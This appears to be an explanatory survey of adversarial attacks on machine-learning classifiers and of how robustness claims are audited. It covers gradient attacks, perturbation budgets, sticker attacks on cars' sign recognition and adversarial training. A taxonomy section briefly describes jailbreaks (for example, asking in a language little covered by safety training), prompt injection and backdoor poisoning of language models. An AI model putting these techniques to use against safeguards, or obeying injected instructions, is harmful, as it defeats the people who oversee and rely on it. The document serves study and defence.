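# Adversarial robustness of machine-learning models and the limits of auditing it

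## Adversarial attacks and the auditor's task

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and of defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Such models filter email, screen files for malware and compare faces with identity documents. Large language models produce text, answer questions and operate other software. An adversarial input is one designed to make a model behave wrongly. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving acceptably under a stated set of attacks.

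Some attacks take little skill. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attempts to fool ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used to verify people's identity. The company found more than 80,000 such attempts in the second half of 2020, some with masks and some with deepfakes or pictures of other people. The taxonomy also describes how attackers got past a commercial detector of phishing pages by cropping or blurring images. Other attacks use mathematics, and these are harder for anyone who has to vouch for a model, because the altered input can look ordinary.

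### How a small change flips a label

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It receives an image as a list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. It multiplies and adds these numbers, using weights set in training, to compute a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. With only two classes, a single score is enough. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) studied detectors of malicious PDF files that label a file legitimate if its score is below zero and malicious otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until most of the training examples get the right label, but it does much less to constrain the scores of inputs unlike any of those examples.

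An attacker can therefore try to lower the score. The attack of Biggio and colleagues starts from a malicious file, x₀, and computes the gradient of the score, which gives the direction in which small changes to the file's features alter the score fastest. It takes a step in the direction that lowers the score, moves the file back to the edge of the permitted region if the step has carried it too far from the original, and repeats until the score stops falling. In symbols, the attacker looks for the x that minimises the score g(x) while the distance d(x, x₀) stays at or below a limit, d_max. The limit represents how much the attacker can change in practice. A spammer can replace only so many words before the message stops making sense, and the author of a malicious PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove it. The attack aims well past the decision boundary, since a defender could catch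 a file that barely crosses it by shifting the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues concluded that attackers could evade such detectors easily.

Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to theoretical work of 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. It drew wide attention when it succeeded against neural networks, which had just become the best image classifiers available. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce it. They got AlexNet, a leading network of the time, to classify every photograph in a randomly chosen set as "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a person could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals. The search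 succeeded on every network and every sample they studied. They named the results "adversarial examples", still the usual term for adversarial inputs to classifiers. The definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, still describes a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted change.

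A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that also made the attack much faster to compute. Suppose that a model adds up weighted pixels. If w is the list of weights, x the image and η the attacker's change, the altered image gets the score w·x + w·η. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to raise pixels with positive weights by ε and lower those with negative weights by the same amount. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the score moves by ε × m × n. Take, as round figures for illustration, an image of 150,000 values, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007. Each value contributes only 0.00007 on average, but together they shift the score by 10.5. The effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than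 ε.

Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same trick to work. Their "fast gradient sign method" computes how the training loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) responds to each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that makes the loss worse:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

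Here J is the loss, θ the model's weights and y the correct label. The method needs only one calculation, whereas earlier methods needed a search. In the field's best-known picture, reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a change with ε = 0.007 makes the network label a photograph of a panda a "gibbon". On a simple model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25, a larger change that still leaves the digits legible to people. A neural network that read all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a high confidence score is no sign that an input is safe.

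### The kinds of attack

All of these attacks leave the trained model as it is and work through its inputs. Attackers have other routes. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they happen, and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. The main kinds, somewhat simplified, are these:

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | Alters an input to a classifier | The classifier gives a wrong label |
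| Jailbreak | Use | Writes a prompt that gets round a language model's restrictions | The model produces what its developer meant it to refuse |
| Prompt injection | Use | Hides instructions in material that a language model reads | The model acts against its user's intent |
| Poisoning | Training | Inserts or alters training data, or tampers with the model | The finished model misbehaves, in general or on chosen inputs |
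| Privacy attack | Use | Queries the model and analyses its answers | The attacker learns about the training data or the model itself |

A jailbreak can be as simple as asking for forbidden content in a language that the developer's safety training hardly covered. An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without talking to the model, by controlling a web page or document that the model will read for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly. They call this attack "indirect" prompt injection and also recognise a direct form, in which the user's own text overrides the application developer's instructions.

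Poisoning attacks corrupt a model while it is learning. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and in 2016 the company took it down less than a day after launch because users' messages had corrupted it. Privacy attacks extract information from a model. In membership inference, for example, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. That alone can be damaging if the data came from patients with a rare disease.

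This discussion covers attacks through the inputs of a model in use, including evasion, jailbreaks and prompt injection. These overlap with other kinds of attack. In a backdoor attack, someone poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a certain pattern appears, and later supplies an input with that pattern. An attacker who has extracted a copy of a model can use it to prepare better evasion attacks on the original.

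### Accidental and deliberate disturbance

Engineers used the word "robust" long before anyone attacked a classifier, mostly to mean resistance to ordinary changes in conditions, such as a dirty camera, fog, or a new hospital scanner that produces slightly different images from the old one. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, call this non-adversarial robustness and keep "adversarial robustness" for resistance to deliberate attempts to cause failure. They add that evidence of robustness to one sort of change does not establish robustness to another.

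Szegedy and colleagues tested the effects of random noise and adversarial changes on the classification of handwritten digits. When they added so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits, 51% were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large made the targeted networks misclassify every digit. A tester who had tried only random noise would have greatly overestimated the networks' robustness.

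The gap arises because the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Random noise raises some pixels and lowers others without regard to their weights, so its effects on the score largely cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses every change so that the effects add up. Training on noisy images gives little protection against such attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with two versions of random noise added, the networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial digits, close to the 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

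### White-box and black-box access

How well an attack works depends partly on what the attacker can see. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal computations, while black-box access is limited to sending inputs and observing outputs. Grey-box access is anything in between.

Gradient-based attacks are easiest with white-box access, because the attacker can calculate the gradient directly. Keeping the weights secret makes an attack harder but does not prevent it, because an attacker with black-box access can estimate the gradient by sending many slightly different inputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it, and try the results on the real target. Biggio and colleagues already allowed for an attacker who gathers similar data and builds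 a stand-in for the detector. This method works because adversarial examples often transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that networks with different designs, or with entirely separate training data, misclassified a good share of the same altered images.

The same terms describe an auditor's access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results. They argue that an auditor who can only send queries will miss failures that ordinary test sets do not reveal, such as jailbreaks, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the merits of black-box access, which yields concrete evidence about the system under audit,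 but defends it as a minimum and so does not really contradict them. In a robustness audit, the auditor can easily have less access than the attacker. An auditor with black-box access can imitate an outside attacker, but can say much less about one who has the weights, either through theft or because the developer published them.

### What an audit is, and who carries it out

Owotogbe and colleagues define an AI audit as a systematic assessment, against specified criteria, of a system, its development or use, and the relevant evidence. The criteria may be technical, organisational, legal or ethical. Other papers use the word more narrowly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats audits of models as consisting of evaluations and red teaming (organised attempts to make a system fail), while *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for the technical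 examination and calls the combination of technical and process checks "assurance". The broader definition is more useful here because it separates a test from the judgement about it.

Suppose a developer claims that a road-sign classifier keeps at least 90% accuracy under random noise of a stated strength, and the classifier scores 92% on a set of test images with that noise added. Even if that figure is correct, it may not support the claim. The auditor has to check whether the images resemble the roads where the product will run, whether the tested model is the version on sale, and whether the developer ran the test once or reported the best of ten runs. The auditor must also state the scope and limits of the conclusion, so that readers do not mistake a finding about random noise for one about adversarial attacks.

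Four sorts of auditor do this work:

- **The developer.** Its staff know the system best and have the fullest access, but they also have an interest in a good result. Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that developers carried out most evaluations of proprietary systems themselves and disclosed the results selectively.
- **An outside assessor that the developer engages.** Specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test AI models from outside the companies that build them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, who want independent experts to verify developers' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information, caution that developers can still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work.
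- **A notified body.** This is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess whether certain products conform to EU law before they go on the market.
- **A public authority.** A regulator may examine a system itself, and government AI safety institutes already test models, which is why *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes them as public auditors.

AI auditing is a younger practice than this list may suggest. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing AI systems, found that most of the audits it examined had no external, independent auditor, and that more than half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. Most AI auditors do not yet have the kind of settled standards that financial auditors and aircraft certifiers follow about who may sign and what the signature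 means.

The term "adversarial audit" can be confusing because it sometimes means an audit done without the audited firm's cooperation, as when researchers set up test accounts on a platform to find out how it treats different users. The auditor is the adversary in that case, and the inputs may be ordinary. An audit of adversarial robustness instead concerns attacks on the model, and the developer may cooperate fully.

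Robustness to attack is hard to audit. A tester can sample random noise and estimate how often a model will fail under more noise of the same kind. Attackers, however, search for inputs that make the model fail, and they can keep searching after the audit ends. Auditors usually cannot rely on proof either. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove security under stated conditions. The widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice.

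## Which attacks a robustness claim covers

The statement "this model is robust" is true or false only once someone specifies which attacks it covers. If it covers every attack, it is false of any model, since an attacker with unlimited freedom could tamper with the weights or paint over an image until it shows something else. If its author doesn't specify the attacks, nobody can refute it, because the author can dismiss any successful attack as outside the claim. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defence needs a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do, because without one its claims are often either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

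Owotogbe and colleagues expect a robustness claim to identify the object assessed, the behaviour it must keep, the conditions under which it must do so, and a criterion for passing. Suppose a company advertises a road-sign classifier as "robust to attack". The table gives a version of this claim that an auditor could test, using invented figures.

| Part of the claim | Vague version | Testable version |
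|---|---|---|
| Object | "Our classifier" | Version 4.2 of the classifier, without the camera and the car around it |
| Behaviour | "Works" | Gives the correct label to a cropped image of a road sign |
| Conditions | "Under attack" | An attacker who knows the weights may change each colour value in the image by up to 8/255 |
| Pass criterion | None | Correct on at least 60% of 5,000 specified test images, whichever allowed change the attacker picks |

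The testable version of the claim is less useful for advertising, but an auditor can look for evidence against it. Readers can also see what it doesn't cover, including stickers, rain and the rest of the car.

### Robust accuracy and the perturbation budget

For classifiers, the usual measure is robust accuracy. Let f be the classifier, x a test image, y its correct label, and S the set of changes that the attacker may make. The classifier is robust on x if f(x + δ) = y for every change δ in S. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this holds:

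robust accuracy = (number of test images with f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S) ÷ (number of test images)

An image counts as a failure if even one change in S is harmful. The attacker may also leave the image alone (δ = 0), so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model gets right. It can be far lower. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined an ordinary network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Nobody can try every change in S, so testers run strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on more images.

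S usually contains every change up to a certain size, ε, called the perturbation budget. There are several ways to measure size. The max-norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the Euclidean norm combines all the changes as in Pythagoras's theorem:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

A digital colour image stores the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A max-norm budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker shift every value in the image by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. This is the most common budget for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

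The two norms allow different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, which exceeds a Euclidean budget of 1.5. Changing two values from 0 to 255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.41, within that budget, but a max-norm of 1, almost 32 times 8/255. A model could therefore pass a test with either budget and fail with the other. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues say that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. An attack outside that threat model may show that the defence is of little practical use, but it does not refute the robustness claim.

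The change a budget allows also depends on how the image values are scaled. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) specifies that its budget applies to images after preprocessing and scaling. For example, if the software divides every value by 0.25 before classification, a budget of 8/255 on the scaled values allows a change of only 2/255 in the original image. Some researchers avoid choosing ε by reporting the average size of the smallest change that causes an error, but they still have to choose a norm.

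### When a small change is not harmless

A perturbation budget is convenient because a small enough change doesn't alter what a picture shows. The original label still applies, so a computer can score a model's answers on thousands of altered images without anyone looking at them.

Whether a change of 8/255 is small enough depends on the images and the viewer. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers of ballot images, describes changes of up to 8/255 as imperceptible and changes of 16/255 as noticeable, based on example images. In the human trial in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), however, people identified altered images more than 80% of the time at 8/255, and more than half the time from 4/255 upwards. *SORA* (2026), a paper on training models to resist attacks, uses 8/255 for most of its datasets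 but only 3/255 for greyscale medical images, partly to avoid accidentally changing their true labels.

Even on CIFAR-10, some changes within the usual size limit alter an image's correct label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust classifier and, in a small study, asked people to label images that had fooled it. They estimated that the original label no longer fit roughly 10% of the attacked images. For example, people no longer agreed that one picture showed a horse. Szegedy and colleagues had fooled networks with changes that people could hardly see, but those were ordinary networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that images designed to fool a robust network are more likely to also fool people.

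When an altered image of a horse no longer looks like a horse, a classifier that changes its answer may be right, but the benchmark counts the change as an error. People would score only about 90% by this measure, so an auditor who set the pass mark at 95% would be requiring the model to ignore differences people can see.

A budget can also exclude changes that hardly matter to people. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of sliding an image sideways by one pixel. Where a black edge meets a white background, some values change from 0 to 255, while a budget of 8/255 allows a change of only 8. Rotating the image by a few degrees has a similar effect. A model can therefore satisfy a claim about 8/255 and still fail on a slightly tilted photograph. Raising ε far enough to include the tilted photograph would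 also let the attacker turn it into a picture of anything. A tester who cares about rotation can instead define S as, say, all rotations of up to 10 degrees, and calculate robust accuracy as before.

Gilmer and colleagues showed that a defence can fail against attacks its budget doesn't cover. They tested the best defence then available for images of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its max-norm budget of 0.3. It had 0% robustness to an attack that altered only the background. They also drew a line across each image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model, and the median number of attempts before an error was six.

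### What real attackers are free to do

Anyone can see a line drawn across a digit, but many attackers have no need to hide what they have done. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of attacker by what they are free to submit:

| Constraint on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| The input must be indistinguishable from a given original | No convincing example found |
| The input must keep the content of a given original | Someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
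| The input must look genuine to a person | A banned visitor who has to get past both face-recognition cameras and guards |
| The input must carry certain content or perform a certain function | A spammer, or an author of malware that still has to run |
| None | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Most research on defences came closest to the case in the first row, the only one for which no compelling real product or service was found. People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping as long as they can follow the fight.

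The definition of robust accuracy starts from an original image x, but many attackers do not have one. A spammer can write a message from scratch, and a thief can hold anything in front of a phone's camera. People who write jailbreaks for language models have similar freedom. An auditor can still describe the attacks in words, such as "every program that steals passwords and still runs", but no distance measure separates those programs from others.

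A sticker on a road sign is a harder case, because it does start from an original image. It changes part of the image greatly, so it exceeds a small max-norm budget, although it might satisfy a limit on the number of altered pixels. A vandal has no reason to respect either limit. Gilmer and colleagues note that covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over takes less skill and works against any model. Designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because wind blows some down.

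An attacker can
submit ordinary, unaltered inputs and hope that the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". Many defences make this easier because they increase the number of errors on ordinary images. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with his colleagues about how much the number of possible errors matters. He argued that security also depends on how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it. For example, his own fast gradient sign method produces a tiny fraction of the possible changes to an image, but it usually succeeds against an undefended model. On either view, a buyer needs to know a model's clean accuracy, its robust accuracy and how often attacks are likely. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

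### A road test of traffic-sign recognition

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. Most later research on such attacks used academic models or only one model of car. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested these attacks on a wider range of products in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024).

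Researchers reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers against two publicly available detection models and relied on them to work on the cars' systems too. On an empty rooftop car park, they drove four recent car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US, past the altered signs. Two of the cars could recognise STOP signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, including one that could recognise both. The researchers tested all 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detection model three times each. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

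The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed on all three runs. In the other two, both involving the same car, the attack hid the STOP sign on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of whether the attacks transferred to other models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs explains part of the difference. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still retained it. Laboratory studies usually measure the share of video frames in which a detector misses a sign, but a car with this kind of memory needs to detect the sign only once.

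Suppose the car has five chances to memorise the sign as it approaches, and a hiding attack has a 50% chance of success each time. The attack has to succeed all five times, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An attack that makes a false sign appear, with the same 50% chance each time, has to succeed only once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. When the researchers applied this reasoning to tests in which the attacker had full access to the detection model, the success rates of the three hiding attacks fell from 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%.

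Memory cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the STOP sign had it. The researchers could not inspect the software to look for other causes. For safety, they drove at only 5 mph. By their formula, a slower approach gives a car more chances to memorise a sign, so the same stickers might work better at normal speed.

The low average also doesn't describe the vulnerable car, which missed the STOP sign every time with two of the six stickers. A claim based on the average that "commercial systems resist these attacks" would be wrong about that car.

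### The model and the system around it

A robustness claim can be about a model or a whole system. The original papers mainly assessed models, whereas Wang and colleagues assessed whole systems. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that failures can arise from interactions between components, so tests of the model alone may not support a conclusion about the whole system.

For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users. The weaknesses they found often lay in the code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed those. For example, if one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next had to process data it was not designed to handle.

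The rest of the system can also make attacks harder. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with thorough knowledge of the software. A system that stops responding after several suspicious inputs can therefore hinder an attacker considerably. Taking input from a camera also helps, because the attacker has to make a physical object instead of editing pixels. The object's effect tends to vary between video frames, which the system could treat as a warning.

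Human review can remove the benefit of an attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a driver gains little by making a traffic camera misread a number plate if the only result is that a person checks the photograph. However, people in the trial described earlier did poorly at spotting the smallest changes, so reviewers cannot catch every attack.

Some components block one attack but help another. A car's memory of signs it has detected makes a real sign harder to hide, but a false one easier to plant. Filters that try to remove adversarial changes before an image reaches the classifier can create a false sense of security. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) reports that attackers who adapted to such filters have broken them easily. To reach a conclusion about the whole system, an auditor has to test it with these components in place, against attackers who know about them.

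Researchers disagree about how much knowledge a claim should assume the attacker has. Ahmed and colleagues argue that only insiders are likely to have the full access that many tests give the attacker, and that this is one reason practitioners take little interest in the subject. They quote an industry survey in which respondents said that it "looks futuristic". They think securing the surrounding system is often more practical than making the model robust, and they propose measuring how long a system withstands an attack. Carlini and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a developer cannot count on keeping the design of a defence secret. They would allow only secrets that the developer can easily replace and that an attacker cannot work out by querying the system, like cryptographic keys. Any claim that depends on secret weights should include that condition, because it will no longer hold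 if the weights leak.

### The case for and against small budgets

Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended measuring errors on inputs changed within a small budget as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to more realistic problems. By 2018 this did not seem to have happened. The best defences trained models directly against changes within the chosen budget, and the protection did not appear to extend to other kinds of attack. Evtimov and colleagues, drawing on their work on deployed systems, similarly argued that most of the attackers who matter in practice cannot make tiny, precise changes to a model's input, and would not be limited to such changes if they could.

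Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness within a small budget does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They still defend the test, arguing that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. This argument is convincing where attackers can upload image files, because those attackers can make every change within the budget and many others. Robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall as the set of allowed changes grows.

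The argument is weaker when the attacker has to work through a camera, because the small changes that fool the model may be impossible to produce with a physical object. Failure at 8/255 is therefore strong evidence against a filter that screens uploaded images, but for a car's sign-recognition system it is only a reason to run physical tests.

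## Why classifiers cannot yet be made robust

Developers can make a classifier much harder to fool with small changes, but nobody has made one as reliable on attacked images as on ordinary ones. The dominant defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training. The best CIFAR-10 model in the main public catalogue still fails on about a quarter of the test images when attacks are limited to the usual perturbation size of 8/255. Researchers disagree about why, and only some of their explanations imply that more data or larger models would eventually solve the problem.

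### Training on the worst allowed change

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss on the training images. Adversarial training adjusts them to lower the loss on the most damaging version of each image that the attacker could produce:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the classifier with weights θ, L is the loss, S is the set of allowed changes, and E is the average over images x with labels y. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most, while in the outer part the developer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average.

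Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers use a short attack called projected gradient descent. With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Compute how the loss responds to each colour value, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. Bring back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original.
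3. Repeat the second step until the attack has taken ten steps.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, using the altered images.
5. Start again with the next batch, attacking the model as it now stands.

The attack has to start afresh each time because a change that fooled yesterday's weights may be harmless to today's.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) studied the inner problem, the search for the most harmful change to an image, by starting the search from many random points. The searches often found changes that were about equally harmful, which suggested that these were nearly the worst ones. The paper presented this as good evidence that developers could make neural networks resistant to adversarial examples. However, a model can learn to resist attacks on its training images without resisting attacks on new ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially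 Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "robust overfitting", in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls significantly.

Adversarial training also takes much more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this in forward passes, each of which turns an image into a label. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, one to get the model's output and two to work out how to adjust the weights. In their version of adversarial training, each of the ten attack steps takes about two, for a total of 20. The attack needs one more pass on the unaltered image, and the final adjustment takes about six because it compares the model's outputs on the altered and unaltered images. The total is about 27 passes, nine times as many as in ordinary training.

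The method also needs more images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers add synthetic ones made by image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million of these for their best model, and training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the model only sorts 32 × 32 pixel photographs into ten classes.

### The best results and what they cost

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores defended models with a standard set of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench's catalogue with that of ordinary models. The table gives the results for the most robust model in each category and the category's average loss of accuracy.

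| Images and budget | Models | Clean accuracy of most robust model | Its robust accuracy | Its gap to the best ordinary model | Average gap to an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 5.9 points | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.99 points | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 20.95 points | 17.47 points |
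| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 12.20 points | 8.52 points |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. Robust accuracy on ImageNet looks better than on CIFAR-100 partly because the attacker has only half the budget.

On CIFAR-10, the most robust model is 5.9 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model. It gets 6.4% of them wrong, nearly 13 times the ordinary model's 0.5%.

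The last column comes closer to measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, since robust models often use older designs than the best ordinary ones. The comparison is still rough, because Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from published sources. For about half of the robust models, no one had published a figure for the exact design, so he used a related one. When he kept only exact matches, the average gap on CIFAR-100 fell from 17.47 to 13.96 points, while the gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 hardly changed.

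Better figures may exist, because the newest model in the catalogue dates from 2024. More recent papers often work with much smaller networks, where there is more room for improvement. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its training method with earlier ones on a small network, where two of the earlier methods reach about 50% robust accuracy and 81–82% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that an addition to another small network raised its accuracy under a combination of attacks by 4.99%, again with a modest loss of clean accuracy. Such gains might carry over to the largest models, but they do not themselves set a new record.

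### Why adversarial examples exist

The oldest of the explanations still in play is the one that Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2014, that many tiny effects add up. It is easy to check for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. Suppose that a model computes a weighted sum of these values and that the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01. An attacker who may change each value by 8/255 can shift the score by

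(8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

If all the weights have the same size, random changes of 8/255 up or down would typically shift the score by only about 0.017. The attack shifts it by 0.96, which flips the label only if the score started within 0.96 of the boundary. In a standard two-class model, a score of 0.85 corresponds to 70% confidence. The attack lowers the score to −0.11, or 47% confidence, and the label flips. A score of 3 corresponds to about 95% confidence, which the attack lowers only to about 88%.

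The calculation explains why a small change to an input can have a large effect on the output, but it describes a weighted sum, not a neural network. Salvatore and colleagues object that if networks behaved like weighted sums, a single step in the right direction would find the worst change. In practice, attacks work better when they take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time, so the curvature of the network's score must also matter.

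In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead that images contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the label. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, and an attacker can overwrite them without changing what a person sees. In their best-known experiment, they altered training images so that a network mistook them for another class, relabelled them with that wrong class, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. Yet the new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the alterations must have contained information that helps to identify the classes.

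Salvatore and colleagues accept that the experimental evidence is strong but doubt that fragile patterns fully explain why networks are vulnerable. If they did, a robust network would only need to ignore those patterns. But when the researchers compared robust and ordinary networks, they found that the two differ much more broadly, in the whole range of images that each confidently assigns to a class.

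They measured this range by starting with random noise and adjusting it until the network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of any one class varied in only about ten directions by the same measure. Images that the network classifies as cats therefore occur almost everywhere in the space of possible images, and most of them look like noise to a person.

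The high dimension of the regions a network assigns to each class could explain why a picture of a dog is always close to something the network calls a cat. In a simplified geometric model, Salvatore and colleagues calculated the distance from a random point to a region that extends in d of 3,072 available directions. The squared distance falls steadily as d grows, from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when the region extends in all of them. Across 18 networks, they found that those with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, and that random images lay further from those regions. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions, far more than real photographs have.

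The main weakness of this evidence is that it is correlational. Nobody trained these networks specifically to have smaller regions, so adversarial training may have caused both the robustness and the smaller regions. The measurements of dimension and robustness are also not fully independent. If a slight change to an image of random noise is enough to make a network confident, the samples will stay close to random noise, which varies in every direction. A high dimension may then partly reflect the network's fragility instead of explaining it. A more convincing test would be to train a network specifically to shrink these regions and see whether it became robust.

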